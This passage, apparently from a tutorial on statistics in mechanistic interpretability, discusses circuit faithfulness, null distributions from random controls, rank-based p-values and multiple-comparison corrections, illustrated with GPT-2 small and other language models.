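A circuit can reproduce the model well on average and still score very badly on some prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is largely benign. They define the model's *behaviour* on a prompt as how far the output measure moves between the corrupted and the clean version. *Unfaithfulness* is how far the ratio of the circuit's behaviour to the full model's lies from 1. For one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew.

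Such scores come mostly from dividing by a very small number. If the full model's behaviour is 0.01 on one prompt and the circuit's is 0.05, the gap is 0.04 and the unfaithfulness is 4. If the model's behaviour is 0.50 on another prompt and the circuit's is 0.40, the gap is larger, at 0.10, but the unfaithfulness is only 0.2. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the worst scores tended to come from prompts where the model hardly showed the behaviour, while the gap itself tended to be larger where the behaviour was strong.

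Wu and colleagues therefore prefer to sum the behaviour over all prompts before dividing. In the example, the totals are 0.51 for the model and 0.45 for the circuit, so the unfaithfulness is 0.06/0.51, or 0.12. This avoids the tiny denominator, but it makes the circuit look more faithful than it is, because the circuit overshoots on one prompt and undershoots on the other, and these errors partly cancel. Summing the absolute gaps instead would give 0.14/0.51, or 0.27.

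The argument is about scoring a whole circuit, so it doesn't show that variation in a single edge's effect is harmless. Wu and colleagues found that when a model shows a behaviour more strongly, its most important edges contribute much more, while the minor edges contribute about the same amount. A weak edge may therefore account for a larger share of the behaviour on prompts where the model barely shows it.

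### Different sentence patterns, different circuits

Wu and colleagues don't think better scoring can fix the variation from rephrasing prompts. They took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in different templates, and found a circuit for each one separately. On the agreement task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them.

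They give exact figures for small models trained on computer code, using two tasks. The first is closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, and the second is continuing correctly after "else" or "elif". Each circuit contained about 5.2 percent of the model's edges. In ordinary models, circuits for prompts from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.37 to 0.38 on the first task and 0.39 to 0.42 on the second. Two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03, so circuits from different templates overlap far more than chance but are far from identical. Some of the mismatch must be noise, because a circuit found on a single prompt is less reliable than one based on an average. But the plots show much higher overlap within a template than between templates, which noise alone wouldn't produce.

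Wu and colleagues also tested whether models trained with most weights forced to zero would reuse one circuit for every template. Cutting the number of nonzero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the overlap between circuits for different templates from 0.31 to 0.34 on the quotation task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the other task. The overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, so the models may simply have used the same components for more tasks.

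In one case, a circuit found for one prompt reversed the model's preference between verb forms on another. The researchers took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one, and the prompt's own circuit gave it a probability 0.07 higher. The first prompt's circuit gave it a probability 0.22 lower. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.13. This is a single pair of prompts, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

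These results seem to conflict with the variance study, where paraphrasing gave the highest overlap of the three procedures. The conflict may arise because Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets. Two datasets with a similar mixture of sentence patterns can yield similar average circuits even if the model handles each pattern differently. A stable average circuit may therefore not describe what the model does on any one kind of sentence.

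### Strong effects behind a weak average

The same blending can make a strong component look weak. The informal post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a feature whose average effect suggested that it mattered for the naming task as a whole. Checking when the feature was active showed that it was involved only in sentences where the repeated name comes first, such as "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to".

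An effect can also be positive on some prompts and negative on others. The post describes this for steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average answer moved smoothly in the intended direction, but a sizeable share of the individual answers moved the opposite way.

The invented head could be a case of this kind. Suppose that ablating it lowers the logit difference by 0.40 on average on the half of the prompts where the repeated name comes first, and raises it by 0.24 on the other half. If the effects within each half have a standard deviation of 0.14, the effects across all the prompts have an average of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.35, the same figures as for the invented head. With ten prompts of each kind, the overall average is still not significant. Within each half,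 the standard error is about 0.045, so one effect is about nine standard errors from zero and the other more than five. The head strongly affects both kinds of prompt, but an analyst who had only the overall average would miss this, whether judging by eye or using a test.

Averaging the absolute effects wouldn't reveal the problem either. That average would be about 0.32 in this case, close to the 0.29 expected for a head whose effects followed a bell curve around 0.08. A plot of the 20 effects, coloured by name order, would show the problem immediately.

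Effects can also cancel within a single prompt, because a component acts at every word position and many automatic methods add up its scores over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another. The scores sum to zero, so the most influential edge in the illustration ranks last.

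To see how often cancellation between positions matters, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the naming task in two ways. One ranking summed the absolute scores over positions, so nothing could cancel. The other summed the signed scores and then dropped the sign of the total. Of the top 1 percent of edges in one ranking, 17.1 percent were missing from the top 1 percent of the other. They also found that an edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. When they scored each position separately on the greater-than task, they got circuits that were about as faithful with far fewer edges.

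As a control, they compared rankings from three different subsets of the prompts, adding up the scores the same way each time. Only 3.9 percent of the top edges changed, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.92. Méloux and colleagues found a much lower index, 0.67, for the same model and task under the bootstrap. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers a few hundred edges (the top 1 percent) and the second only about 20, and because sums that ignore signs are more stable than signed averages. But they suggest that how an analyst combines the scores can change a ranking more than a new sample of prompts would.

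The post recommends reporting the variance of an effect next to its mean, but warns that high variance can have several causes. Splitting the prompts by a property chosen in advance, such as name order, can show whether opposite effects in different groups are one of those causes. The post also cautions against trying one grouping after another, or removing prompts until the variance looks small, because either can produce a tidy pattern by chance.

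## Null distributions: whether an effect exceeds that of an irrelevant component

A weak effect can reappear on every new set of prompts and still be no larger than the effect of ablating an irrelevant component. To find out whether the invented head's effect of 0.08 is unusual, the analyst compares it with the *null distribution*, which is the distribution of effects from irrelevant components. The analyst estimates this distribution by ablating random controls.

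Zero is often the wrong point of comparison, because removing irrelevant components can also change the result on average. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) ablated groups of heads in several language models and measured the *loss*, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next word. In Pythia 1B on ordinary text, removing nine candidate heads raised the loss by only 0.05, but removing nine random heads lowered it by 0.24 on average. The candidates therefore look unimportant only when their effect is compared with zero rather than with the effect of random heads.

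### From controls to a p-value

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference population, such as all the other heads in the model.
2. Match the controls to the candidate on features that affect the damage whatever the task is, mainly the layer, the number of components removed and the size of their activations.
3. Ablate every control exactly as the candidate, with the same kind of replacement, the same prompts and the same output measure.
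4. Count the controls whose effect is at least as extreme as the candidate's, and compute

p = (controls at least as extreme + 1) / (controls + 1).

The formula adds 1 to both numbers because the candidate is ranked along with the controls. If the candidate were an ordinary member of the population, it would be equally likely to land in any place. With 19 controls, it would rank first one time in 20, the same odds as picking the real plot from a line-up of 20 by chance. Without the added 1, a candidate that had a larger effect than all 19 controls would get a p-value of zero, which would imply that an ordinary component could never rank first.

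The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of controls. With five controls it is 1/6, or about 0.17, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. More controls also make the p-value more precise. If 5 percent of the population has an effect at least as large as the candidate's, the p-value will typically be off by about 0.02 in either direction with 99 controls, and by about 0.007 with 999.

### The invented head among 143 others

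On 2,000 independent prompts, the invented head's average effect is clearly not zero. Suppose the analyst now ablates the other 143 heads on the same prompts and finds that 43 of them have an effect of at least 0.08. Then

p = (43 + 1) / (143 + 1) = 44/144 ≈ 0.31.

The effect is about ten standard errors from zero, but it is ordinary for this model, since nearly a third of the heads cause at least as much damage when ablated.

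This calculation counts only drops in the logit difference. If another 12 heads *raise* it by at least 0.08, and the analyst cares about an effect's size but not its sign, p becomes 56/144, or 0.39. The analyst should decide whether to count increases before looking at the effects.

Both the candidate and the controls need to be measured on enough prompts. If the other heads vary as much as this one, each average over 20 prompts has a standard error of about 0.078, so about 22 of the 143 control heads would show a drop of at least 0.08 even if none had any effect. Measuring the candidate on 2,000 prompts and the controls on 20 would not help, because noise would still spread out the controls' averages and make a real effect hard to distinguish from them. To include the uncertainty from the prompts, the analyst can recompute all 144 averages on each bootstrap resample of the prompts and rank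 the heads again.

The p of 0.31 ranks the candidate against other heads, some of which are surely relevant. The 43 heads with an effect of at least 0.08 probably include name movers and other members of the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Relevant heads in the comparison raise p, so a high value doesn't show that the candidate is irrelevant. The analyst could get closer to a clean null by leaving out the 26 known heads. Suppose the candidate isn't one of them and 20 of them were among the 43. That leaves 117 controls, 23 of which have an effect of at least 0.08, so p falls to 24/118, or 0.20, and the candidate's effect still looks ordinary.

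A head's effect in the same experiment is not a valid reason to exclude it from the controls. If an analyst dropped all 43 heads with effects above 0.08, assuming that any such head must matter, the 100 remaining controls would all be weaker than the candidate. The p-value would fall to 1/101, or about 0.01, without any new evidence.

### Matching the controls

On almost any task, removing some heads does more damage than removing others. A head in the first layer can influence every later layer, while a head in the last layer can only change the output directly, which is a good reason to compare a head with others in its own layer. But in GPT-2 small this leaves only 11 controls, so p can never be lower than 1/12, or about 0.08. For a head in a middle layer, adding the heads in the two neighbouring layers gives 35 controls and lowers the minimum to 1/36, or about 0.03.

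A candidate with several heads needs controls with the same number of heads. One of Xu's candidates was a group of five heads in the first layer of OLMo 1B, another small open model. That layer has 16 heads, so the controls were random sets of five from the other 11. Any two such sets share more than two heads on average, so these controls are less informative than independent ones.

The size of the activation matters because a larger disturbance usually does more harm. The analyst can choose control heads whose ablation shifts the residual stream by a similar amount, or add a random vector of the same length to the stream. Kousar and Zia's shuffled disturbances are based on the same idea.

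However, matching controls on too many features can hide a real effect. A name mover may have a large output because it is important for the task. If the analyst accepts only controls that write equally large vectors at the same position and attend to the same words, those controls may well be other name movers, and the candidate's effect will not stand out.

Random directions are easier to produce in large numbers than random heads. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, used them as controls in small transformers and small Mamba models, which update a running state instead of using attention. One task was to track whether the number of ones in a string was odd or even, and another was to track how deeply brackets were nested. Jiang trained a probe to read the answer from a layer's activations, deleted the direction the probe used, and measured how far the model's accuracy fell. The controls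 were 500 random directions in the same layer, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/501, or about 0.002.

A random direction is a weak control because it usually carries little of the variance in the activations. In a layer with 128 numbers, it carries 1/128 of the variance on average, and most of the probe directions carried tens of times as much. Deleting them might have done more damage simply because it removed more. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to the probe direction's. In all four combinations of task and model tested this way, deleting the probe direction did more damage than deleting any of the 200, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. Deleting a matched direction lowered accuracy by less than 0.01 percent on average.

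The controls may not have closely matched the probe direction's variance. Jiang aimed for a variance within 20 percent of the probe direction's but widened the range if fewer than 200 random directions qualified. Random directions with tens of times the average variance are extremely rare, and 10,000 draws would probably contain hardly any. If the probe direction had that much variance, most of the controls would have had considerably less.

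When Jiang deleted many directions at once, he or she used random subspaces with the same number of dimensions as controls. On the bracket task, deleting 100 of the 128 dimensions in a transformer's first layer removed 93 percent of the accuracy above chance when the probes chose the dimensions, and 59 percent when they were random. Deleting 32 dimensions removed 83 percent and 4 percent, respectively. The smaller deletion gives a much clearer comparison, because removing most of a layer does great damage whichever dimensions the analyst picks.

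Even if ablating a direction has a larger effect than ablating any control, the direction may not be necessary for the task. After deleting the probe direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Suppose a layer stores the answer twice, as the pair (y, y), and later layers read only the first copy. Deleting that copy ruins the output, although the layer still contains the answer. A low p-value is then evidence that the model depends on that copy, but not that it is the only copy.

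Random heads, random directions and the two other common kinds of control give p-values for different null hypotheses.

| Control | Null hypothesis | What a small p-value leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random components | The candidate's effect is typical of components of its kind | Whether the candidate's role is specific to the task |
| Random directions | Deleting this direction does no more damage than deleting another one in the same layer | Whether the same information also exists elsewhere in the layer |
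| Random circuits | The circuit reproduces the model no better than random circuits of a chosen size | Whether every edge in the circuit contributes |
| Networks with randomised weights | The method finds an equally good explanation in a network that has learned nothing | Which part of the trained network is responsible |

### Random circuits

Shi and colleagues did the founding work on null distributions for circuits. They tested six benchmark circuits from earlier research. Two perform the naming task and the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Two come from much smaller transformers. The *induction* circuit continues a sequence by repeating what followed the same word earlier, and the *docstring* circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The last two are synthetic circuits made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights,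 so the researchers knew the true circuits.

The *sufficiency* test compares the candidate's faithfulness with that of random circuits. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by adding random paths from the input to the output until it has the desired number of edges. They drew 100 random circuits for each comparison.

The test computes p under the null hypothesis that the candidate beats fewer than 90 percent of random circuits on faithfulness, rather than with the rank formula. With 100 random circuits, the candidate has to beat at least 96 to reject the null at the 0.05 level, because a candidate that beats 90 percent of all random circuits would beat 96 or more out of 100 only about 2 percent of the time, but 95 or more about 6 percent of the time.

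With 100 controls, the rank formula happens to require the same number of wins, since beating 96 gives a p-value of 5/101, or just under 0.05. But with 10,000 controls, Shi and colleagues' test requires a candidate to beat about 90.5 percent of them, while the rank formula requires about 95 percent. Passing their test means that the candidate belongs in the top tenth, whereas a low rank-based p-value means that a random circuit would rarely do so well. Both methods treat a circuit's average score over the prompts as exact, so neither accounts for uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

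Outperforming a random circuit of the same size is weak evidence for a candidate circuit, because the random circuit will usually miss most of the paths that matter. Shi and colleagues therefore made the random circuits larger. They report that the naming and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 percent the size of the full model, and that the same was true of the induction and docstring circuits at 30 percent. A very large random circuit will often contain the whole candidate, in which case it should do about as well.

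In the *partial necessity* test, the analyst removes the candidate circuit from the model and checks whether this does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits previously found in trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn only from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include any edges, the docstring circuit failed. Its model has only four layers, so a random circuit may often contain some of the candidate's own edges, which would make the test harder to pass.

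A result from Shi and colleagues should make analysts cautious about this test. They ablated edges in GPT-2 small by inserting activations from a similar prompt with key details changed, such as the names. On both the naming and the greater-than task, ablating the entire model this way did *less* damage than ablating the circuit alone. One possible reason is that a model run entirely on a sentence with other names has no information favoring Mary or John, so its logit difference is near zero. If only some activations come from that sentence, the rest of the model may push the logit difference below zero. The anomaly disappeared under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

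Two stricter tests do not use random circuits. *Equivalence* requires the circuit to outperform the full model on about half the prompts, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The naming circuit outperformed the full model on 24 percent of prompts, and the other three circuits from trained models did so on 3 to 10 percent. *Independence* requires that the model's performance without the circuit have no statistical relationship with the full model's performance. Of these four circuits, only the induction circuit met this requirement, with a p-value of 0.67.

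| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | More faithful than random circuits with this share of the model | More damaging to remove than random circuits from the rest of the model / the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | not reported | not reported |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 30 percent | Yes / yes |
| Naming | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90 percent | Yes / yes |
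| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90 percent | Yes / yes |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass (disputed below) | 30 percent | Yes / no |

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if they don't find a significant difference or relationship, so a small or noisy dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these two tests miss a real departure from the ideal. The induction circuit's pass on independence is therefore hard to interpret, especially because the induction dataset contains only 40 sequences.

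### Testing a single weak edge

*Minimality* is the test that bears most directly on weak effects, because it examines the circuit one edge at a time. For each edge, Shi and colleagues compute

effect of an edge = average over prompts of |circuit's score with the edge − circuit's score without it|.

An average of absolute values is above zero even for an edge that only adds noise, but this doesn't bias the comparison with random edges because their effects are averaged the same way.

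The random edges come from *inflated* circuits. Shi and colleagues add one random path to the candidate circuit, pick one of the new edges at random, and remove it. They assume the added path is unnecessary, so they treat the change in score as the effect of removing an irrelevant edge. They repeat this 10,000 times for each of the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for each of the other circuits.

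The null hypothesis is that the candidate edge has a larger effect than more than 90 percent of these random edges. Rejecting it means that the edge is unnecessary. A circuit fails the minimality test if at least one of its edges is unnecessary after a correction for the number of edges tested. The test therefore presumes that each edge is necessary, unlike most tests, which presume that there is no effect.

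This reversal can change the conclusion about a weak edge. Suppose an edge has a larger effect than 85 percent of 10,000 random edges. The rank formula gives a p-value of about 0.15, so an analyst would conclude only that the data don't show the edge to be special. Under Shi and colleagues' null hypothesis, the p-value is tiny because 85 percent is so far below 90, and the analyst would call the edge unnecessary. The invented head has a larger effect than 100 of the 143 other heads, or 70 percent. If those heads stood in for the random edges, the invented head would fail Shi and colleagues' test by a wide margin.

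The same test could be used to choose the threshold τ in ACDC, which analysts otherwise set by hand after trying several constants. They could keep the edges whose effect exceeds that of 90 percent of the random ones, so that the cutoff adjusts to the model and the task. Analysts would still have to choose the percentage, but it means the same thing from one experiment to the next.

In GPT-2 small, the edges the test identified were dispensable. Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit in order, starting with those whose removal had changed the score least. The greater-than circuit was just as faithful after losing about half its edges, and the naming circuit after losing about 20 percent. The naming circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as more edges were removed, perhaps because some of its heads make the correct name less likely.

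The docstring circuit shows how the test can be too lenient. According to the main text, the circuit passes, yet Shi and colleagues could remove a few of its edges without any loss of faithfulness. This happens because removing a random edge from this small model changes almost nothing. If random edges have effects of about 0.001, an edge with an effect of 0.005 easily exceeds 90 percent of them but is still far too weak to matter for a behaviour of size 3.

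Shi and colleagues' appendix contradicts their main text on the docstring circuit. The appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing, and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from the random ones. The docstring verdict is therefore unreliable. The problem with near-zero controls would still arise in any model where random edges do almost nothing.

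The opposite error can happen if some of the random paths are relevant to the task. A published circuit may leave out edges that contribute to the task, and some of the random paths will contain them. These edges widen the null distribution, so more of the circuit's own weak edges look unnecessary. As with the invented head's rank among 143 others, the result depends on how many relevant components the controls include.

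### What five controls can show

Running controls takes computation, and some researchers use very few. Xu tested whether heads that tend to focus on the same inputs form working circuits. Xu used a clustering method to pick candidate groups of heads, zero-ablated each group on 2,000 prompts, and compared it with five random sets of the same number of heads.

With so few controls, Xu relied mainly on a *z-score*:

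z = (candidate's effect − average effect of the controls) / standard deviation of the controls' effects.

A group passed if removing it worsened the loss, the accuracy and the logit of the correct word. At least one of these measures also had to have a z-score beyond 1.8, and at most one of the five controls could match or exceed the group's effect on the loss.

The last condition is weak. If one control in five matches the candidate, the rank formula gives 2/6, or 0.33, which is slightly worse than the invented head's 0.31. If the candidate beats all five, the formula still gives 1/6, or 0.17. All four groups that passed beat all five controls on the loss for which Xu reports the comparison, but an ordinary group would do so by chance about one time in six.

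A z-score can provide stronger evidence than a rank because it measures how far the candidate lies from the controls. But it requires an assumption about the shape of the controls' distribution, and a standard deviation estimated from five controls is very imprecise. If the distribution is normal with a known average and standard deviation, about 4 percent of irrelevant candidates would lie more than 1.8 standard deviations above the average. That figure rises to about 9 percent when both values are estimated from five controls, and rises further if the analyst can choose the best of three output measures.

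Xu's results also show why a large z-score doesn't mean a large effect. In OLMo 1B, removing a group of five heads on artificial repeated sequences raised the loss by 1.85. The controls raised it by 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.69, so z was 1.83. Removing a different group of ten heads on ordinary text raised the loss by only 1.44, but z was 36 because the controls all changed the loss by nearly the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.043. Xu warns against reading the 36 as the strongest effect. A sixth or seventh control with a slightly different result could have lowered the score considerably, though hardly enough to make the effect look ordinary.

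The choice of output measure made a similar difference. For the nine heads in Pythia 1B, z was only 1.95 on the loss but −52.5 on the logit of the correct word. Removing the heads lowered this logit by 3.0, and Xu suggests that later parts of the model compensated for much of the damage to the overall prediction. An analyst who looked only at the loss might have dismissed the heads' effect as weak.

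The direction of an effect matters as much as its distance from the null distribution. Xu also tested a group of 22 heads in OLMoE, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each word through only a few of its many subnetworks. On the subset of inputs where the clustering method had found this group, removing it changed the loss far more than removing random heads did (z = −5.6), but it improved the loss, by 0.65. This effect might well be significant in a two-sided test. It is strong evidence that the 22 heads are unusual, but not that they help the model predict these inputs.

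### Networks that have learned nothing

A fourth kind of control replaces the whole network with copies that have random weights. Méloux and colleagues propose repeating the full analysis on these copies to deal with findings like those of the dead salmon. For circuit discovery, the analyst would search each copy for its best circuit and record that circuit's faithfulness. The p-value then comes from the same rank formula, with the random networks as the controls.

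Repeating the full analysis on each random network is the main advantage of this method, because it accounts for the chance fits that turn up when searching through many circuits. The analyst compares the circuit found in the trained model with the best one found in each random network, so both come from a search. A comparison with randomly drawn circuits doesn't account for these chance fits.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, using 20 random networks for each. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a result is significant at the 0.05 level only if it beats all 20.

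In the first task, probes used BERT's activations for 1,000 sentences from film reviews to predict whether each review was positive. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. The later layers came closer. In the second task, the probes had to identify parts of speech. All layers again did well compared with a simple baseline, but only the middle ones beat the random networks. The third task was to predict the location of places from their names. The final layers of Pythia-160M clearly beat networks that kept the trained word representations but had random weights everywhere else.

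BERT's layers may still contain learned information about sentiment despite the first result. A single random network that happens to do well raises p above 0.05, so the test can easily miss a modest difference. With 200 random networks, a layer could score below nine of them and still have a p-value of 10/201, just under 0.05.

None of these experiments involved ablation, and the method seems poorly suited to judging a single weak head. Random weights don't systematically favor Mary over John, so a random network's logit difference on the naming task should average about zero, and ablating one of its heads will probably change that average very little. The invented head's effect of 0.08 might easily exceed the effects in 500 random networks, but so would the effects of many other heads in the trained model. The comparison would show that training produced something the head influences, which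 was already clear. Random networks are more useful for testing whether a circuit-finding method produces convincing results when there is nothing to find.

### Heads that matter for everything

Random controls can also make a component look more specific to a task than it is. Some parts of a network are important for nearly every task, so ablating them will affect the naming task more than ablating random components. Li and Subramani (2026) added a second comparison to check for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They studied six tasks, including the naming task, addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five language models with two to four billion parameters.

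For each task, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and kept the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They zero-ablated this set and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. They first compared the result with ablating random sets from outside the circuit that had the same numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks. On five of the six tasks, removing the circuit clearly lowered accuracy more than removing a random set. The exception was a Boolean logic task.

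Matching by type matters because MLP blocks make up a much larger share of the circuits than of the model as a whole. In Llama-3.2-3B, they are about 4 percent of all components but up to 41 percent of a circuit. A random set drawn without regard to type would consist almost entirely of heads, and the comparison would mostly show that MLP blocks matter more than heads.

But matching can leave too few controls. Only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components are MLP blocks, and one of the two search methods built its circuits in the Gemma models almost entirely from these blocks. A circuit of about 20 MLP blocks would leave only about six from which to draw a matched set.

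In the second comparison, Li and Subramani ablated the circuits for the *other* five tasks and measured the damage to the original task. They call the difference the *specificity gap*:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.

For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with the other. For example, removing the circuit for addition did nearly as much damage to a different task as removing that task's own circuit. With the first method, the circuits for any two tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, so they largely consisted of the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the marker at the beginning of the text, whatever the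 task.

Circuits made of single neurons from the MLP blocks were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few of the same neurons appeared from one prompt to the next. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts typically made up only about 4 percent of a single prompt's circuit, compared with 78 to 89 percent for heads and MLP blocks. The neuron circuit for the naming task was also an exception, since removing it didn't lower accuracy on that task.

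An analyst could apply the same comparison to a single head. Suppose ablating the invented head also lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference on the subject-verb agreement task by 3 percent, about as much as on the naming task. The head would then seem to serve a general function in the model, even if its effect had been larger than that of every random control. If the effect on agreement were close to zero, it would be more plausible that the head helps handle names, although it would still rank 44th out of 144 on the naming task.

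## Picking the strongest effects out of many

Suppose two analysts ablate the same head over 200 prompts, and both find an average effect of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.025. A test against zero gives a p-value of about 0.0014. The first analyst chose the head in advance because earlier work suggested that it tracks repeated names. The second ablated all 144 heads and picked this one from the results. The first has strong evidence that the head's average effect isn't zero, but the second has much weaker evidence, because a search over 144 heads is more likely to turn up a small p-value by chance. Even if no head had any effect, the probability that at least one of 144 independent results would have a p-value of 0.0014 or lower is almost 20 percent.

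If none of the 144 heads had an effect, about seven (0.05 × 144) would still have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, on average. Nine heads below 0.05 is therefore only slightly more than we would expect by chance. Results from the same prompts aren't independent, so false positives may occur together, but their average number stays the same.

### Three ways to correct for the search

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. This keeps the probability of at least one false positive, the *familywise error rate*, at or below 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent. The number of tests has to include every head the analyst looked at, not just those in the final report.

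*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never accepts fewer effects. The analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/144, the next with 0.05/143 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The gain is small when most heads fail.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient standard. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the effects that pass, counted as zero if none pass. To keep it at or below a chosen level q, the analyst follows three steps:

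1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th p-value with q × i/m.
3. Find the last one that is within its limit, and accept that effect and all those before it.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure to a trial of a new way to give a clot-dissolving drug after a heart attack. One group of results contained 15 comparisons, nine of them with p-values below 0.05. These nine included a claimed reduction in deaths, with a p-value of 0.0095. Only three of the 15 results pass Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033, and the reduction in deaths is not one of them. It does pass under the new procedure with q = 0.05, because it has the fourth-smallest p-value, which only has to be below 0.05 × 4/15, or 0.013.

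The three corrections treat the invented head differently. Suppose its p-value of 0.0014 is the 27th smallest, and the 26 heads with smaller p-values all pass.

| Rule | Threshold for the invented head | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | Yes |
| Bonferroni | 0.05/144 = 0.00035 | No |
| Holm | 0.05/118 = 0.00042 | No |
| False discovery rate of 5 percent | 0.05 × 27/144 = 0.0094 | Yes |

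The invented head passes the last rule only because of the 26 stronger heads. If it had been the only head with a small p-value, it would have needed a p-value of at most 0.00035 to pass. The false discovery rate of 5 percent applies to the list of 27 as a whole, so one or two of those heads may well be false positives. False positives are most likely to be at the weak end of the list, so the invented head's chance of being one could be much higher than 5 percent.

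False-discovery-rate control suits screening. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of testing many chemicals as possible drugs, where researchers want as many candidates as possible but too many false leads would burden the next stage. They consider the familywise error rate important when a single error would probably spoil the conclusion. This applies to a claim that one particular head, found by searching, helps with the naming task, so that claim calls for a Holm or Bonferroni correction.

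Their proof assumes independent tests, but these tests use the same prompts, and the heads feed into one another. A stricter version of the procedure works under any dependence between tests. It divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/144, or about 5.55. The invented head's limit would fall to 0.0017, and the head would still narrowly pass.

### The smallest p-value that controls can give

With enough prompts, a test against zero can give a very small p-value, but a comparison with random controls can never give one below 1/(number of controls + 1). That minimum is 1/144, or about 0.007, for a head ranked among all 144 heads, and 1/501, or about 0.002, with Jiang's 500 random directions.

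To reach Bonferroni's threshold of 1/2,880, the analyst needs at least 2,879 controls, and the candidate has to beat all of them. GPT-2 small has only 143 other heads, so no head could pass if the other heads are the controls, not even a name mover. The analyst would have to use controls that are easy to produce in large numbers, such as random directions.

Switching to the false discovery rate doesn't help an analyst who ranks the heads only against each other. Some head always comes first, so rank alone can't show that a head is unusual. Without ties, the p-values are 1/144, 2/144 and so on up to 1, whatever the effects are. The i-th p-value is 20 times its limit of 0.05 × i/144, so no head can pass.

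With 500 separate controls, heads can pass only if at least six pass together. If six heads beat all 500 controls, each has a p-value of 1/501, or about 0.0020, which is just below the limit of 0.05 × 6/144, or about 0.0021. Five heads alone can't pass because their limit is about 0.0017, and 500 controls can't give a p-value below 1/501.

### Why the strongest effects look too strong

A measured effect is the true effect plus sampling error. The heads with the largest measured effects tend to be ones whose error happened to be positive, so an analyst who picks them will overestimate their effects on average. Suppose all 144 heads had a true average effect of 0.08. On 20 prompts, with a standard error of 0.078, the largest measured average would typically be about 0.29, but the expected average for that same head on fresh prompts would still be 0.08.

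A significance threshold also exaggerates weak effects. With 20 prompts, an average has to reach about 0.16 to be significant at 0.05, so a head with a true effect of 0.08 can pass only if its measured effect is at least double the true one. A Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to about 0.34, more than four times the true effect. The correction reduces false claims, but it worsens the exaggeration of weak effects that still pass. With 2,000 prompts the problem nearly disappears, because the head would pass almost every time, whether random error raised or lowered its measured effect.

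Testing a head on the prompts used to select it is circular, because the lucky errors that got it selected also count as evidence for it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this "double dipping". They examined all 134 brain-scanning papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 42 percent of them. The distortion may often be small or affect only a minor result, so they didn't conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong.

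To show that a strict threshold doesn't prevent the problem, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under D. They selected voxels that were more active under A than D, correcting properly for multiple tests, and then compared A with B on the same data. The true difference was zero, but the measured difference was significant in 20 of 100 simulations instead of the expected five, because voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their activity under A.

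Circuit analysts could make this mistake when they ask what a selected head does. Suppose an analyst has 180 prompts with the repeated name first and 20 with it second, averages the effect for each order, and selects the heads with the largest sum of the two averages. The average over 20 prompts is much noisier, so the selection favours heads whose average for that order happened to be high. When tested on the same prompts, the selected heads would tend to appear more important when the repeated name comes second. This bias would disappear if both groups had the same number of prompts and equal noise.

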